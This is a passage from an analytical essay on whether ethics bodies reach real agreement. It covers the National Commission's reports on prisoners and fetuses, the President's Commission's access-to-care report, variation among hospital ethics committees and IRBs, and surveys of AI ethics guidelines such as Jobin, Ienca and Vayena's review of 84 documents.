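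Long acquaintance cannot explain the National Commission's first agreement, though, because the members finished their report on fetuses, perhaps their most divisive subject, less than six months after taking office.

### Facts the members did not expect

Respondents from the National Commission credited commissioned papers and studies more often than any other item on Gray's list. The psychosurgery studies had removed much of the case for a ban, but what the commissioners learned about prisons made that subject harder.

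Jonsen told OHRP that coercion in prisons was very different from what he and his colleagues had imagined. Inmates were not being ordered to volunteer, but research had become part of a system in which prisoners rewarded their friends and punished their enemies. At the state prison in Jackson, Michigan, the staff compared the 792 men in the drug-testing pool with a random sample of other inmates and found that the volunteers were disproportionately white, though Tuskegee might have led people to expect the opposite. The men the visitors interviewed there complained mainly about the prison rather than the research.

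King remembered fierce arguments over the prisoner report and considered it the commission's least satisfactory. The members focused on whether prisoners could consent freely because they did not know how to judge what counts as a burden or a benefit inside a prison. New facts help people agree when they disagree about the facts, as the members did over psychosurgery. Facts help less with a question such as whether an embryo is a person, and the President's Council divided on that question after hearing from scientists.

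### An official who had to answer

King called the Secretary's duty to respond to the National Commission's recommendations "critical" and a hidden power. None of Gray's respondents from that commission mentioned it, perhaps because they took it for granted. The President's Commission had no such provision, and its staff thought this helped explain why the government never acted on their report about compensating injured research subjects. The National Academies also suggests that the National Commission might not have changed the regulations without this duty.

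All this evidence concerns what happened after the members had agreed, and later commissions often agreed when no official had to respond to them. The duty to respond clearly helped get rules adopted, but it was not always enough, since the department never finished its rules on patients in mental institutions.

King believed that the commission also benefited from seeming unimportant. Its meetings were public and major newspapers regularly covered them, but people in Washington did not think the members had any power, so lobbyists and politicians mostly left them alone. An exception was a public hearing on psychosurgery, which activists disrupted and brought to an end. Later commissions had less protection, because by then people in Washington knew that a bioethics commission could change federal rules.

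### Leaving abortion aside

The National Commission could write rules for fetal research without deciding whether abortion was wrong. Its members would not have agreed on that question; King said that some were avowedly pro-life and others avowedly pro-choice. Gray reports that Senators Edward Kennedy and James Buckley, who had negotiated the moratorium on fetal research, both visibly took part in choosing the members.

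Later bodies had more trouble separating the two questions. According to the National Academies, partisan feeling about abortion played a major role in the failure of the congressional ethics board, the fetal tissue panel, and the attempts to revive the Ethics Advisory Board. Gray's respondents praised the President's Commission for keeping its report on genetic screening out of the "abortion quagmire".

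Toulmin thought the trouble with the abortion debate was how people argued, not the subject itself. He pointed out that Thomas Aquinas and the old common law had both weighed the considerations differently at different stages of pregnancy. He thought the debate became hopeless when one side insisted on an unqualified right to life and the other on an unqualified right to choose. If he was right, a commission could make progress on abortion by discussing kinds of cases, but no national commission has tried.

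The fetal tissue panel is some evidence against him. Its members had a specific case to discuss, and four of them still refused to treat the use of the tissue separately from the abortion. A group can leave a question aside only if the people who care most about it consent. This looks like the condition closest to necessary for agreement, since the formal splits on later national bodies were over embryos or fetal tissue.

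### Were the members simply alike?

A different explanation is that the commissioners had so much in common that their rival moral theories hardly mattered. The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects listed its eleven members' posts in its reports. Nine worked at universities or, in Karen Lebacqz's case, a seminary, and several held high office there. None of the eleven was a prisoner or former research subject chosen to speak for others like them.

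People in such positions might well share a belief in informed consent and expert review, whatever moral theory they held. King partly agreed, saying that the members were "a part of the culture" of the time, with its emphasis on the individual, and that the Belmont Report captured that culture's prevailing norms.

The prisoner report is the best evidence for the explanation that the commissioners agreed because they lived similar lives. Commissioners from several moral traditions recommended conditions that they knew none of the prisons they had investigated could meet. The inmates they were trying to protect wanted the research to go on, and King said that some saw the commissioners as "meddling liberals". The sharpest disagreement was between the commissioners and people who lived very different lives. If moral theories had made the difference, it should have been among the commissioners.

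But the commissioners were less alike than their jobs suggest. Three were women, including two Black women, Height and King, which King said was unusual for a national commission at the time. The commissioners also held opposite views on abortion. Similar education and class did not produce agreement on later bodies either. George taught at Princeton and Sandel at Harvard, and they could not agree about cloned embryos. Shared background may explain agreement about consent and risk, but it does not produce agreement where a member's outlook determines who has a right to protection.

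Toulmin took the commissioners' agreement as evidence that people can be surer of a verdict about a case than of any moral theory. But if they agreed because of a common upbringing, their agreement shows only that people from similar backgrounds feel sure of similar things. Comparing American commissions with one another would do little to settle which explanation is right, because their members have mostly come from the same few professions. A better test would be to ask whether groups of prisoners, or of parents whose children have leukemia, reach the same verdicts on the National Commission's cases.

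## Is commission consensus thin, elite or manufactured?

If similar backgrounds helped the commissioners agree, outsiders have less reason to defer to their agreement. Critics have raised similar doubts about bioethics commissions in general. Some say members agree only by saying very little. Others say that members come from too narrow a class to speak for the public, or that the people who appoint and run a commission largely decide its conclusions in advance.

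### A right that became an obligation

The best-documented example of thin agreement is the President's Commission's 1983 report on access to health care, *Securing Access to Health Care*. Congress had asked about the ethical implications of differences in the availability of care by income or place of residence, and the commissioners added race and ethnic origin. In 1952 an earlier presidential commission had called access to the means of health "a basic human right". The President's Commission wrote instead that society has an ethical obligation to ensure that everyone can get an adequate level of care without excessive burdens.

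The commissioners gave three reasons for avoiding the word "right". No federal appellate court had found a constitutional right to health care. An obligation does not always create a matching right, since a person may have a duty to help the needy even if none of them is entitled to her help. And a government can act without such a right, as when it enforces traffic rules. The commissioners expressly took no position on whether the obligation they described implied a right, so members who believed in a right to health care and members who did not could endorse the same statement.

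Ronald Bayer complained that this change in wording deprived poor patients of their best political language. Benjamin quotes a further objection from Bayer's *Ethics, Politics, and Access to Health Care* (1984), that the wording implied reform comes when powerful people recognize their duties, not when people with little power demand what they are owed. *Retreat from the Right to Health Care* (Arras 1984) called the change "a significant retrenchment of our public commitment" to the needy. Baruch Brody thought that the country lacked a policy on access because its citizens disagreed about justice, and that a phrase everyone could accept therefore hid the disagreement that most needed discussion.

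Allen Buchanan, the report's principal staff author, was still defending its approach 24 years later. In *Healthcare* (2007), a transcript of a President's Council on Bioethics meeting, he argued that theories of a right to health care are too controversial and abstract to settle what a government should provide. But he argued that most of them support a legal entitlement to some adequate level of care, mainly because the more generous alternatives are implausible. A right to every treatment with any benefit would ignore scarcity, and a right to care as good as anyone else's would forbid people to spend their own money on more.

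Buchanan admitted that no theory could define "adequate", and that public institutions would have to work it out. He also said that Americans still had not agreed to guarantee everyone an adequate level of care. Instead they practiced what he called "duty dumping", blaming hospitals or insurers for neglecting duties that nobody had assigned them. This gives Bayer's complaint some force, because each part of society can easily pass on an obligation that falls on society as a whole. The commissioners had tried to prevent this by giving the federal government ultimate responsibility when markets, charity and the states fall short.

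That was a considerable concession from Ronald Reagan's appointees, so the agreement was not empty. The commissioners also concluded from the standard that public money should bring everyone up to an adequate level of care before it pays for extra care for people who already have enough. They applied this to the tax exemption for employers' health insurance payments, which cost federal and state governments an estimated $30.7 billion in 1983. The exemption had encouraged generous insurance plans, and the commissioners judged that a well-designed cut to it would be unlikely to harm anyone's access to adequate care.

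The only dissenter, the Harvard surgeon H. Thomas Ballantine, objected to consequences of this kind. He firmly supported the ethical standard but refused to sign because he thought the later chapters exaggerated the system's failures and pushed policymakers toward more federal spending and control. All eleven members therefore accepted the general principle but split 10 to 1 over the evidence and what followed from it. This is nearly the opposite of the pattern Stephen Toulmin reported from the National Commission. It suggests that a group can also agree by keeping to generalities, and that such agreement gives less guidance.

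### Debating means and leaving ends alone

The sociologist John Evans describes a different kind of thinness. In The New Atlantis' *On Bioethics in Public*, a former member of the President's Council summarizes Evans's argument that writers on bioethics debated which goals medicine and science should pursue until the mid-1970s, after which national commissions increasingly took certain goals for granted and debated the best means to them. Evans argues that people brought this change about deliberately, to protect scientists from public oversight, by giving that oversight to advisory commissions instead of elected legislators. He does not think a more diverse society made the change inevitable.

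The National Commission fits the first part of this account fairly well. Its members assumed that medical research was worth doing and asked under what conditions researchers should be allowed to do it. They considered ends in particular cases, such as when they required that research on sick children yield knowledge of "vital importance". But nobody had asked them whether the country should want so much medical progress, and they did not take up the question.

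The motive is harder to establish. The House had voted overwhelmingly for a permanent ban on fetal research, and the commissioners did shield scientists from legislators by recommending that the moratorium be lifted. But their conditions for research on prisoners blocked drug trials that the industry and the department both wanted to continue, which a body designed to protect researchers would have been unlikely to do.

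The President's Council tried to bring ends back into the discussion. The order that created it freed its members from having to reach a single position. They spent the second session of their first meeting on "The Birth-Mark", a Nathaniel Hawthorne story about a scientist whose wife dies when he tries to remove her only blemish. The physician Jerome Groopman complained in the *New Yorker* that policy on stem cells should rest on facts, not literature. But facts alone cannot show whether human perfection is worth pursuing, which is the subject of the story. The former member concedes that discussion of this sort makes agreement "a relatively rare achievement" and yields few recommendations. If he is right, the earlier commissions agreed partly because they did not discuss ends.

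### Who was in the room

In 1988, thirty-three physicians, bioethicists and medical economists from ten countries met in Appleton, Wisconsin, and wrote "The Appleton Consensus", a set of guidelines for stopping medical treatment. Benjamin doubts that the group was broad enough for the word "consensus" to add any moral weight, because it had no seats for nurses or for patients as such. Readers cannot assume that its members considered every reasonable view.

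The same doubt applies to the access report. Seven of the eleven commissioners who voted on it were physicians, and they were deciding what society owes to patients. The commission did hear from patients in Atlanta in April 1982, when people from several southern states described their difficulties in getting and paying for care, and its members visited a clinic in a low-income neighborhood. One commissioner, John Moran, objected to using such stories in the report. Ballantine called the cases "undesirable but not surprising" in a country of 226 million people. They had a point, since a few stories cannot show how common a problem is, but the patients had no vote on how much weight their evidence should get.

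Dan Brock, who worked on the commission's staff, defends commissions in a way that partly answers this objection. He argues that ordinary people reason about ethics every day, and that philosophers do the same thing more systematically. A commission's conclusions depend on its arguments, which anyone can examine, and not on its members' rank. He therefore thinks it would be odd for a commission to announce, by 6 votes to 5, that patients have a moral right to refuse life support.

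Brock says that appointers choose diverse members for their varied experience and training. This implies that a group with no members who have the relevant experience lacks something it needs. He also lists conditions that often lead people to judge badly, such as haste, ignorance of relevant facts and fixed commitments. He warns about judgments that affect a person's own interests, because people easily find reasons to excuse themselves from burdens they would place on others. Congress guarded against this in 1974 by keeping researchers one short of a majority on the National Commission. The President's Commission had no such protection against a majority of doctors when it considered who should pay for care.

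Some scholars would judge commissions mainly as public forums, by how well they take up the public's concerns, follow public opinion, and learn how average citizens settle moral questions about health care. The national commissions did some of this. They held open hearings, and a survey for the President's Commission found that two-thirds of the public wanted doctors to tell them more about what treatments cost. But hearings tend to attract organized groups and people with strong opinions, so they are a poor guide to how most citizens would decide a hard case.

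Including more kinds of people would not answer the objection of H. Tristram Engelhardt, a physician and philosopher. In *The Foundations of Bioethics* he argued that people from different moral traditions meet as "moral strangers", that secular reason cannot give them a common morality with any definite content, and that they can cooperate only with one another's permission. If he is right, agreement among commissioners shows that they had compatible outlooks, and it has no authority over anyone who did not join in it.

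Engelhardt's view easily explains some shared verdicts. Everyone can condemn the Tuskegee study because the researchers deceived the men and never had their permission. The rules on children are harder for him to explain, because a five-year-old cannot give permission and the commissioners still agreed on how much risk she may bear. He could correctly reply that their agreement does not prove them right, but that doesn't show that there was no right answer.

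### Ways to arrange an agreement

The most public dispute over appointments concerned the President's Council. On the day it first met, in January 2002, the *Washington Post* reported that some observers considered it "politically stacked". Arthur Caplan called it "a council of clones", meaning copies of its chairman, Leon Kass. The former member says the facts did not support these charges. For example, the *Post* listed the political scientist James Q. Wilson among the conservatives without mentioning that he had defended human cloning in print.

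Ronald Bailey of *Reason* magazine tested the charge of packing more carefully by looking up what the eighteen members had written and guessing how they would vote. He expected at least 16 to 2 against cloning to produce children and 10 to 8 against cloning for research. The actual votes were 17 to 0 and 10 to 7. The close vote on research cloning counts against the charge. But since an outsider could predict the results so closely from the members' earlier writings, months of discussion probably changed few votes.

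The majority also depended on the options members had. Two of them, Francis Fukuyama and Rebecca Dresser, did not oppose research cloning in principle but wanted more debate and a system of regulation first, so they could support a moratorium. If the only choices had been a ban or regulated research, and both had chosen regulated research, the vote would have been 9 to 8 for allowing it.

The choice of words can have a similar effect. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences had recommended a ban on cloning to produce children and described the production of cloned embryos for stem cells as "a very different procedure". When its chairman, Irving Weissman, appeared before the Council, a member asked how he would tell apart two cloned embryos, one from each procedure. Weissman acknowledged that he could not do so by looking at them or testing their genes. He said that the purpose was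 what mattered, and compared the embryos to a rifle, which is the same object whether its owner wants to kill someone or practice on a target.

Weissman's answer was a reasonable moral position, but the committee's vocabulary had made it look like a biological fact. J. Benjamin Hurlbut's *Experiments in Democracy* (2017), a study of the American embryo debates, is largely about such struggles over the terms of argument. Hurlbut argues that the two sides were also fighting over who may decide what counts as a reasonable contribution to public debate. If experts fix the vocabulary first, people who object to it can seem to misunderstand the science when they actually disagree about the ethics. This problem is more serious than biased appointments because it can affect even a commission whose members are fair.

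Staff and chairmen can also influence the result, as Ballantine claimed they had with the access report. He said the commission canceled one day of a three-day meeting in December 1982, and that after seven hours of amendments the members approved the draft without discussing it as a whole. He thought none of them could have been certain exactly what was in it. Morris Abram, the chairman, replied that the subject had been on the agenda at 13 of the commission's 27 meetings. He also denied that the views were the staff's, saying commissioners had written sentences, sections and "virtually entire chapters".

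Abram's numbers are less reassuring given the dates of the members' terms. Eight of the commissioners who had worked on the study left between October 1981 and August 1982. Ballantine arrived that August, according to the President's Commission's *Summing Up* (1983). At least eight of the eleven people who voted in December must therefore have missed the first hearing, in March 1981. The commission had considered the subject at length, but members who had since left did much of that work.

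Members can also produce false agreement without any outside pressure. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis used "groupthink" to describe what happens when people in a close-knit group want unanimity so much that they stop assessing the alternatives realistically. The physician Bernard Lo applied the idea to ethics committees, warning that they might avoid controversial subjects, underestimate risks, or accept secondhand information uncritically. He suggested that the chair ask for doubts or appoint members to argue against the majority.

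Janis would have expected groupthink in the National Commission, whose members dined and worked together for years. There are a few signs of it, such as Kenneth Ryan's reluctance to reopen the definition of respect for persons when Tom Beauchamp thought the definition was confused. But the members also argued for a year over one rule about sick children and then published two dissents from it. A group that put harmony first would have dropped the rule or worded it vaguely enough for everyone to sign.

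### When agreement adds moral weight

Jonathan Moreno, a philosopher who has written at length on consensus in bioethics, treats it as a process of inquiry more than as a result. As Benjamin quotes him, members bring their own views to a new problem but may not hold them so strongly that they insist on seeing them "represented in the solution". Discussion can then change their minds, and the agreement remains open to revision. Defenders of commissions do not claim that agreement makes a conclusion true. Moreno's account fits the President's Commission's discussions of life support much better than the Council's discussions of embryos, on which members arrived with settled convictions.

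Benjamin's defense covers settled convictions too. He accepts that people hold many reasonable outlooks and that impartial reason cannot always choose between them, but a hospital or a country often needs a single policy. He distinguishes being rational from being reasonable. A doctor who cares only about saving lives is rational if he tricks a patient into a beneficial operation, but he isn't reasonable, because he gives the patient's aims no weight. Reasonable people who need a common policy will look for one that respects each other's views. Benjamin excludes outlooks that systematically ignore human suffering or treat people merely as means, so he does not have to accommodate a defender of slavery.

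On this account, an agreement carries weight if the group meets certain conditions, and anyone who rejects it must then show what is wrong with it. Benjamin adds that a recommendation must be specific enough to use and one that the wider public could not reasonably reject. The table applies his tests to two bodies.

| Benjamin's test | National Commission | Access report |
|---|---|---|
| Broad expertise, with emphasis on patients and citizens | Weak: visits and hearings, but no seats for prisoners or former subjects | Weak: patients testified, but seven of eleven members were physicians |
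| Fair hearing for all reasonable positions | Fairly good: invited papers, printed dissents | Mixed: rival theories of justice left unresolved |
| No person or faction dominates | Good: members elected the chairman and removed the first director | Disputed between Ballantine and Abram |
| Informed, unforced agreement | Good: nearly the same members throughout | Doubtful: most voters joined late |
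| Specific enough to use | Yes, for most rules | Only partly |
| Public cannot reasonably reject it | Doubtful for prisoners | Probably, since even the dissenter accepted the standard |

The last two tests are in tension, because a vague recommendation gives people less to reject. Benjamin thinks a group that cannot pass both should admit it. He served on a committee that wrote principles for distributing transplant organs in the early 1990s. Its members gave medical benefit and fairness equal status, although some of them personally ranked one above the other. A subcommittee then considered whether patients who had destroyed their livers by drinking, but had since stopped, should compete equally for new ones. After a straw vote of 3 to 2, its members decided that they could not in good conscience answer as a group, and the full committee published the arguments on both sides.

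The National Commission does better on these tests than the President's Commission does on access to care. The charge that its consensus was thin mostly fails for its detailed rules. It is stronger for the Belmont Report, whose three principles the members accepted without settling what they meant, and for the phrase "minor increase" in risk, which they left local boards to interpret. The charge that the consensus was manufactured is also weak, though the Secretary chose the members and the staff wrote much of the text.

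The charge of elitism is the hardest to answer. The commissioners went into prisons and asked inmates for their views, which is more than most advisory bodies do. The bad conditions they found gave them a good reason to overrule the volunteers who wanted the research to continue. But the volunteers could reasonably complain that the new conditions would take away the better housing and other advantages that research had offered, while nothing in the rules required anyone to improve the prisons. A prisoner with a vote on the commission might have persuaded the others to address that loss, or might at least have written a dissent.

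## Do hospital ethics committees reach the same answer on the same case?

A national commission usually takes up a question once, so nobody can tell whether a different set of members would have agreed on a different answer. Hospital ethics committees offer a better test, because thousands of American hospitals have one and their patients present many of the same problems. The committees are standing groups, made up mostly of hospital staff, that advise on moral questions in patient care. They are separate from institutional review boards, which review research.

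Two committees could each be unanimous about the same patient and still give opposite advice, so agreement within one committee doesn't show that another would reach the same answer. To learn whether the answer depended on who the members were, someone has to put the same case to many committees.

### Who sits on them

Only 1 percent of American hospitals had an ethics committee in 1983, according to *Health Care Ethics Consultation in the United States* (2016). *Clinical Ethics Consultation: Ethics matter to all of us!* (2025) notes that the Joint Commission, the main body that accredits American hospitals, has required them since 1992 to have some way of handling ethical questions in patient care.

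Ellen Fox, a physician, led national surveys of these services in 1999–2000 and 2017–18. *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (Fox, Danis and colleagues, 2021) reports the second, which questioned the person most involved in ethics at 462 of 600 randomly sampled general hospitals. The researchers estimated that 86 percent of hospitals had a consultation service, up from 81 percent, and that the services handled about 68,000 cases a year, nearly twice as many as before. Almost all of the increase came from large hospitals. The median service still handled three cases a year, and one in seven handled none.

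A full ethics committee seldom meets to consider a patient's case. A small team usually handles it, and in large hospitals one consultant often works alone.

| Beds | Median cases a year | Full committee (% of cases) | Small team (% of cases) | One consultant (% of cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–99 | 1 | 26.9 | 53.9 | 19.1 |
| 100–199 | 4 | 25.5 | 44.1 | 30.5 |
| 200–299 | 6 | 20.5 | 60.9 | 18.6 |
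| 300–399 | 14 | 13.7 | 62.2 | 24.1 |
| 400–499 | 26.5 | 8.1 | 44.9 | 47.0 |
| 500 or more | 32 | 8.5 | 51.6 | 39.8 |

Physicians and nurses each make up a little under a quarter of the people who do this work. Social workers, chaplains and administrators make up around 10 percent each, lay people 4 percent and philosophers 3 percent. Only 8 percent have completed a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics, and about 41 percent learned the work without formal supervision.

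### From request to recommendation

At every hospital with an active ethics consultation service in Fox's second survey, anyone involved in a case could ask for a consultation. For example, a nurse could ask for one if they believed doctors were keeping a man on a ventilator against his earlier wishes. Patients and families never ask for one at 56 percent of hospitals. About 59 percent of consultations involve a conflict.

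The consultants first have to work out what the question is, which can be the hardest part, because the nurse may know only that something seems wrong. They then gather the facts, perhaps under headings like Jonsen's four topics. Nearly all services regularly read the patient's chart, 70 percent talk one-on-one with the patient or family, and 63 percent see the patient. *Characterization of patients requiring inpatient hospital ethics consults* describes an ethics team at the University of California, Irvine, that included several physicians and members from nursing, legal affairs and spiritual services. The team usually met the treating doctors within 24 hours to discuss recommendations, and met the patient only when it saw a need.

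The recommendation is only advice. *Ethics consultations* (2022), part of the American Medical Association's code, says that nobody should have to accept it, but that doctors who decline should explain why. The code also tells consultants to inform patients of a consultation and seek their agreement to take part. But only 25 percent of the services in the survey required notifying the patient or a surrogate, while 55 percent required notifying the attending physician.

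Services also differ in the kind of answer they give. On average, they recommend a single best course of action in 46 percent of cases and describe a range of acceptable ones in 50 percent. But about 8 percent of services always recommend a single course, and 15 percent never do. One hospital's consultants might therefore tell the man's family that the doctors should stop the ventilator, while another's might say that stopping or continuing would be acceptable. The two groups could agree about the patient and differ only about how far consultants should go in advising.

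### One patient, seven versions

In a survey published in 1993, Fox and Carol Stocking asked 154 people at an annual meeting of the Society for Bioethics Consultation about seven imaginary cases. Most of them sat on ethics committees, and 62 percent were ethics consultants. In each case, the patient was in a persistent vegetative state, meaning he was awake at times but had no awareness. The cases differed in what he had written in advance about treatment and what his family wanted.

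The respondents generally agreed on only one of the seven cases. When the patient's written instructions and his family both called for stopping treatment, 93 percent recommended stopping everything that prolonged his life. Their recommendations in the other six cases varied considerably, and none of them followed the patient's instructions every time. They also considered the family's wishes, the law and the use of scarce resources, and their answers depended partly on whether they would want such treatment themselves.

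A casuist would expect a result like this, since the case the respondents agreed on is the closest to a competent patient's refusal. But the respondents were specialists, and Fox and Stocking changed only two features of a simple case. Someone who gives most weight to autonomy would have expected agreement wherever the patient had left clear instructions.

An important limit of the survey is that respondents answered alone and on paper. Discussion might have led them to agree, as it did the members of the President's Commission on life support, or it might have produced several unanimous groups with different answers. Evidence on whole committees is scarcer. *Clinical Ethics Consultation* compares analyses of an Alzheimer's case by only four experts, American and Japanese. All four wanted the people involved to reach a consensus, but they made different recommendations.

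Consultants often achieve consensus in a particular case. *Clinical Ethics Consultation in Neurology* describes 27 consultations, 21 of which ended with a recommendation that everyone involved accepted. Thirteen of these recommended starting or continuing treatment, and seven recommended limiting it. This is good evidence that consultants can help families and doctors agree, but it doesn't show that another team would have led the same families to the same plan.

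### Identical research proposals

IRBs are easier to compare than hospital ethics committees because researchers can send the same written proposal to many boards. In 1982 Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz reported doing this with three proposals. Of the 32 boards they approached at major universities with medical schools, 22 took part. Each proposal raised serious ethical issues and had a flawed scientific design and an incomplete consent form. According to the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, the boards' judgments varied and a substantial number approved the flawed designs. Most boards objected to the consent forms but did not consistently identify the same deficiencies.

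The chairman of one participating board replied that boards were not responsible for judging scientific design. If other boards shared his view, some of the variation came from disagreement about what their job was. But design matters ethically too, because a study that cannot answer its question exposes people to needless risk. Rowan Chlebowski reported in 1984 that another board, at a teaching hospital, deferred some proposals for this reason, and that its members were unanimous in 97 percent of cases. Goldman and Katz's results suggest that a board whose members agree this often can still reach different decisions from other boards.

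Later comparisons found variation in more routine matters. *Variability among institutional review boards' decisions* (2001) compared sixteen boards that had reviewed the same protocol for a trial of two ways of ventilating patients' lungs. The boards differed in several of the research practices they approved and in how fully their consent forms covered the basic elements of informed consent. The forms' reading level ranged from eighth grade to beyond high school. *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials* covered 68 hospitals that considered the same study, where approval took between one and 303 days. Some boards exempted the study from review, most gave it a quicker review by fewer people, and 17 percent sent it to the full board.

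In his dissent from the National Commission's report on children, Robert Cooke warned that boards would interpret a "minor" increase in risk differently. None of these studies isolates that phrase, but the differences they found make his prediction more plausible. Research on the boards is also limited. *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) found 43 empirical studies of American IRBs, although Congress had required the boards since 1974.

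Board members often defend variation as a reflection of their communities' values. Interviews with members suggest that it comes more from their personalities and from how many people look for possible problems. The regulations allow these differences because they set criteria and let each board decide how to apply them. Thomas Harter, who chairs an IRB, conceded in *IRBs Inconsistently Assess Scientific Merit* that there was concern about inconsistency.

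One remedy is to rely on a single IRB, as federal rules have required since 2020 for most federally funded studies that involve several American institutions. This ends the conflicting instructions and much of the delay, but it does not improve the chosen board's judgment, and it makes it harder to notice when other boards would have disagreed.

### Two committees that could not agree

The philosopher Ruth Macklin described a hospital ethics committee that had to write a policy on blood transfusions for Jehovah's Witnesses. As Benjamin recounts her story, the committee could not agree about pregnant patients. Some members believed a pregnant Witness had the same right to control her body as any other adult Witness. Some physicians replied that the fetus was a "second patient" and that they could not in good conscience let the woman refuse a transfusion she needed to survive.

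The members debated this for two years and reversed themselves several times. They finally described the competing principles instead of setting a policy, and left the decision to the patient and her doctor. An adult's informed refusal of blood is one of the clearest cases in medical ethics, but the members no longer agreed once a single fact was added.

The members were honest about their failure, and two years of reversals suggest they listened to one another. But their solution returned the decision to the two people whose disagreement had created the need for a policy. A woman's treatment could depend on whether the doctor on duty regarded the fetus as a patient. The National Commission also left some questions about fetal research undecided, but it at least named a third party to decide them.

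The transplant committee on which Benjamin served had a stronger reason to want a common answer, because it advised the United Network for Organ Sharing, which runs the American transplant system. In 1991 the committee considered settling conflicts between medical benefit, fairness and patients' choices by intuition, case by case. It rejected this because people's intuitions differ so much that the committee would either deadlock or patients would be treated differently between transplant centers and even within one. It also rejected a fixed ranking of the principles, since any ranking would have unacceptable consequences in some situation.

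The committee compromised between benefit and fairness, but after its 3 to 2 straw vote it left open whether alcoholic patients who had stopped drinking should be eligible for livers. Each transplant center could therefore go on deciding for itself whether to put such patients on its waiting list, which was the unevenness the committee had hoped to avoid. A national rule based on the 3 to 2 vote would have prevented this, but five different people might easily have voted the other way.

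### What standing committees can and cannot offer

A standing committee will see several similar cases, which a temporary commission seldom does, so its members can build the stock of settled cases that casuistry needs. Bosompim, Aultman and Pope (2024), in *Specific Trends in Pediatric Ethical Decision-Making*, reviewed 18 years of consultations at a children's hospital to see which problems recurred and what the staff needed to learn. Most hospitals have far fewer consultations to draw on, and a service that handles one case a year may wait decades for a close match.

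IRBs see many more cases but make little systematic use of them. Holly Fernandez Lynch, who helped lead a University of Pennsylvania pilot project on summarizing board decisions as precedents, told Relias Media that boards often rely on institutional memory (*IRBs Strive to Improve Consistency of Study Protocol Decisions*). She compared them with courts, whose judges publish their reasons and must take earlier rulings into account. A hospital that follows only its own precedents, rather than a shared record like the courts', will treat its own patients more consistently, but its decisions may move no closer to those of other hospitals.

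Committees can also earn trust from the people who work with them. In a study for the National Commission in the mid-1970s, 96 percent or more of researchers and board members agreed that IRB review had protected subjects at least to some extent. However, people tended to view a board less favorably if it asked for more information or changes, so a board's popularity is poor evidence of how well it protects subjects. Evidence about hospital committees is weaker still. *AJOB article at center of focus on hospital ethics consultation*, published by Bioethics Today, quotes the physician and bioethicist Howard Brody as saying that if ethics committees were a drug, "they would not be approved". Only 19 percent of hospitals formally evaluate their consultation service, down from 28 percent in 2000, and few of those ask the people who took part.

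Local knowledge is a better argument for hospital committees than for IRBs. Consultants at the bedside may learn that a patient signed his instructions after watching his brother die on a ventilator, which a distant board would not know. Two hospitals can therefore be right to give different advice about patients whose records look identical. But local knowledge doesn't justify the variation in the 1993 survey, because all the respondents had the same facts.

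Some critics would stop seeking a common answer. *The Failure of the Consult Model* (2007) draws on Fox's first survey to propose replacing ethics consultation with mediation, in which a neutral person helps the parties work out their own agreement. Different outcomes for similar patients would then not be a problem, as long as the parties had agreed freely. Mediation suits a dispute between a competent patient and her doctor fairly well, but it works less well when the patient is unconscious or a small child, because the person with the most at stake cannot take part.

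Neither IRBs nor hospital ethics committees offer much of an appeal. In the mid-1970s study, only about half of the IRBs had an appeals procedure, and it was for investigators. Under the federal regulations, an institution's officials may stop research that its IRB has approved but may not approve research that the IRB has rejected. A hospital ethics committee has less need for an appeals procedure because its advice isn't binding. Still, a doctor with the committee's support is in a strong position against a family that disagrees. The family can reject the advice, try to move the patient or go to court, but it usually cannot ask a second committee to consider the case.

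## Why have AI ethics bodies agreed on principles but not on cases?

Hospital ethics committees and IRBs often give different answers, but they have to give one because a patient or a research proposal is waiting. Most bodies that have written ethical norms for AI had no such case to decide, and they wrote very similar lists of principles. Toulmin remembered almost the reverse from the National Commission, whose members agreed about cases and became confused when they turned to principles.

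### Eighty-four guidelines

The best-known survey of principles and guidelines for ethical AI, by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), collected 84 documents, 88 percent of them from after 2016. Private companies had written 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and Britain together accounted for 34, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own.

Jobin and colleagues sorted the documents' contents under eleven principles. No principle appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half. The researchers found that the issuers meant very different things by those five.

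| Principle | Documents, out of 84 | What the issuers differed about |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | What to disclose: source code, uses of data, limitations, even investments |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Whether to prevent bias, let people challenge decisions, or share AI's benefits |
| Avoiding harm | 60 | Whether to avoid harm at all costs or weigh it against benefits |
| Responsibility | 60 | Whether only human beings can be accountable |
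| Privacy | 47 | Whether to rely on technical measures, more research or regulation |

Some differences followed the issuers' interests. To make AI more transparent, data protection offices and nonprofits mainly proposed audits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions. Companies also mentioned discrimination much less often than fairness or bias.

The principles can also conflict. To check whether its hiring software treats Black applicants fairly, a company may need to record every applicant's race, which some would rather keep private. A body that endorses both fairness and privacy has not told the company what to do. Jobin and colleagues found that the guidelines they reviewed did not make clear which principle should have priority in such conflicts, or who should enforce any of them.

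The counts probably overstate even the agreement on principles. Jobin and colleagues included some twenty terms under justice and fairness, from consistency and diversity to redress, so a company that promised consistent results and a trade union that demanded compensation for victims would both count as supporters. The 84 documents were also not all independent opinions, since the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, issued three of them, and Microsoft, IBM and Intel issued two each.

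Later surveys find much the same. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) lists several, including one that found 22 principles in 22 guidelines and a 2023 survey that found 17 in 200. The number of principles seems to depend mainly on how finely the surveyor divides them. *Toward Effective AI Governance* (2025), a review of earlier reviews, also reports a recurring core set. But *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) repeats a complaint critics were already making in 2019, that there is little evidence the documents have changed how anyone designs AI systems.

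### Red lines in Brussels

In 2018 the European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, with 52 members from industry, universities and civil society. The group published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) lists the group's four principles as respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and "explicability", which roughly means that people should be able to find out how a system reached its decision. The first three closely resemble Beauchamp and Childress's principles for medicine. The guidelines also set out seven requirements, such as human oversight and technical robustness, which the Victorian Law Reform Commission reproduces in *Examples of international principles*.

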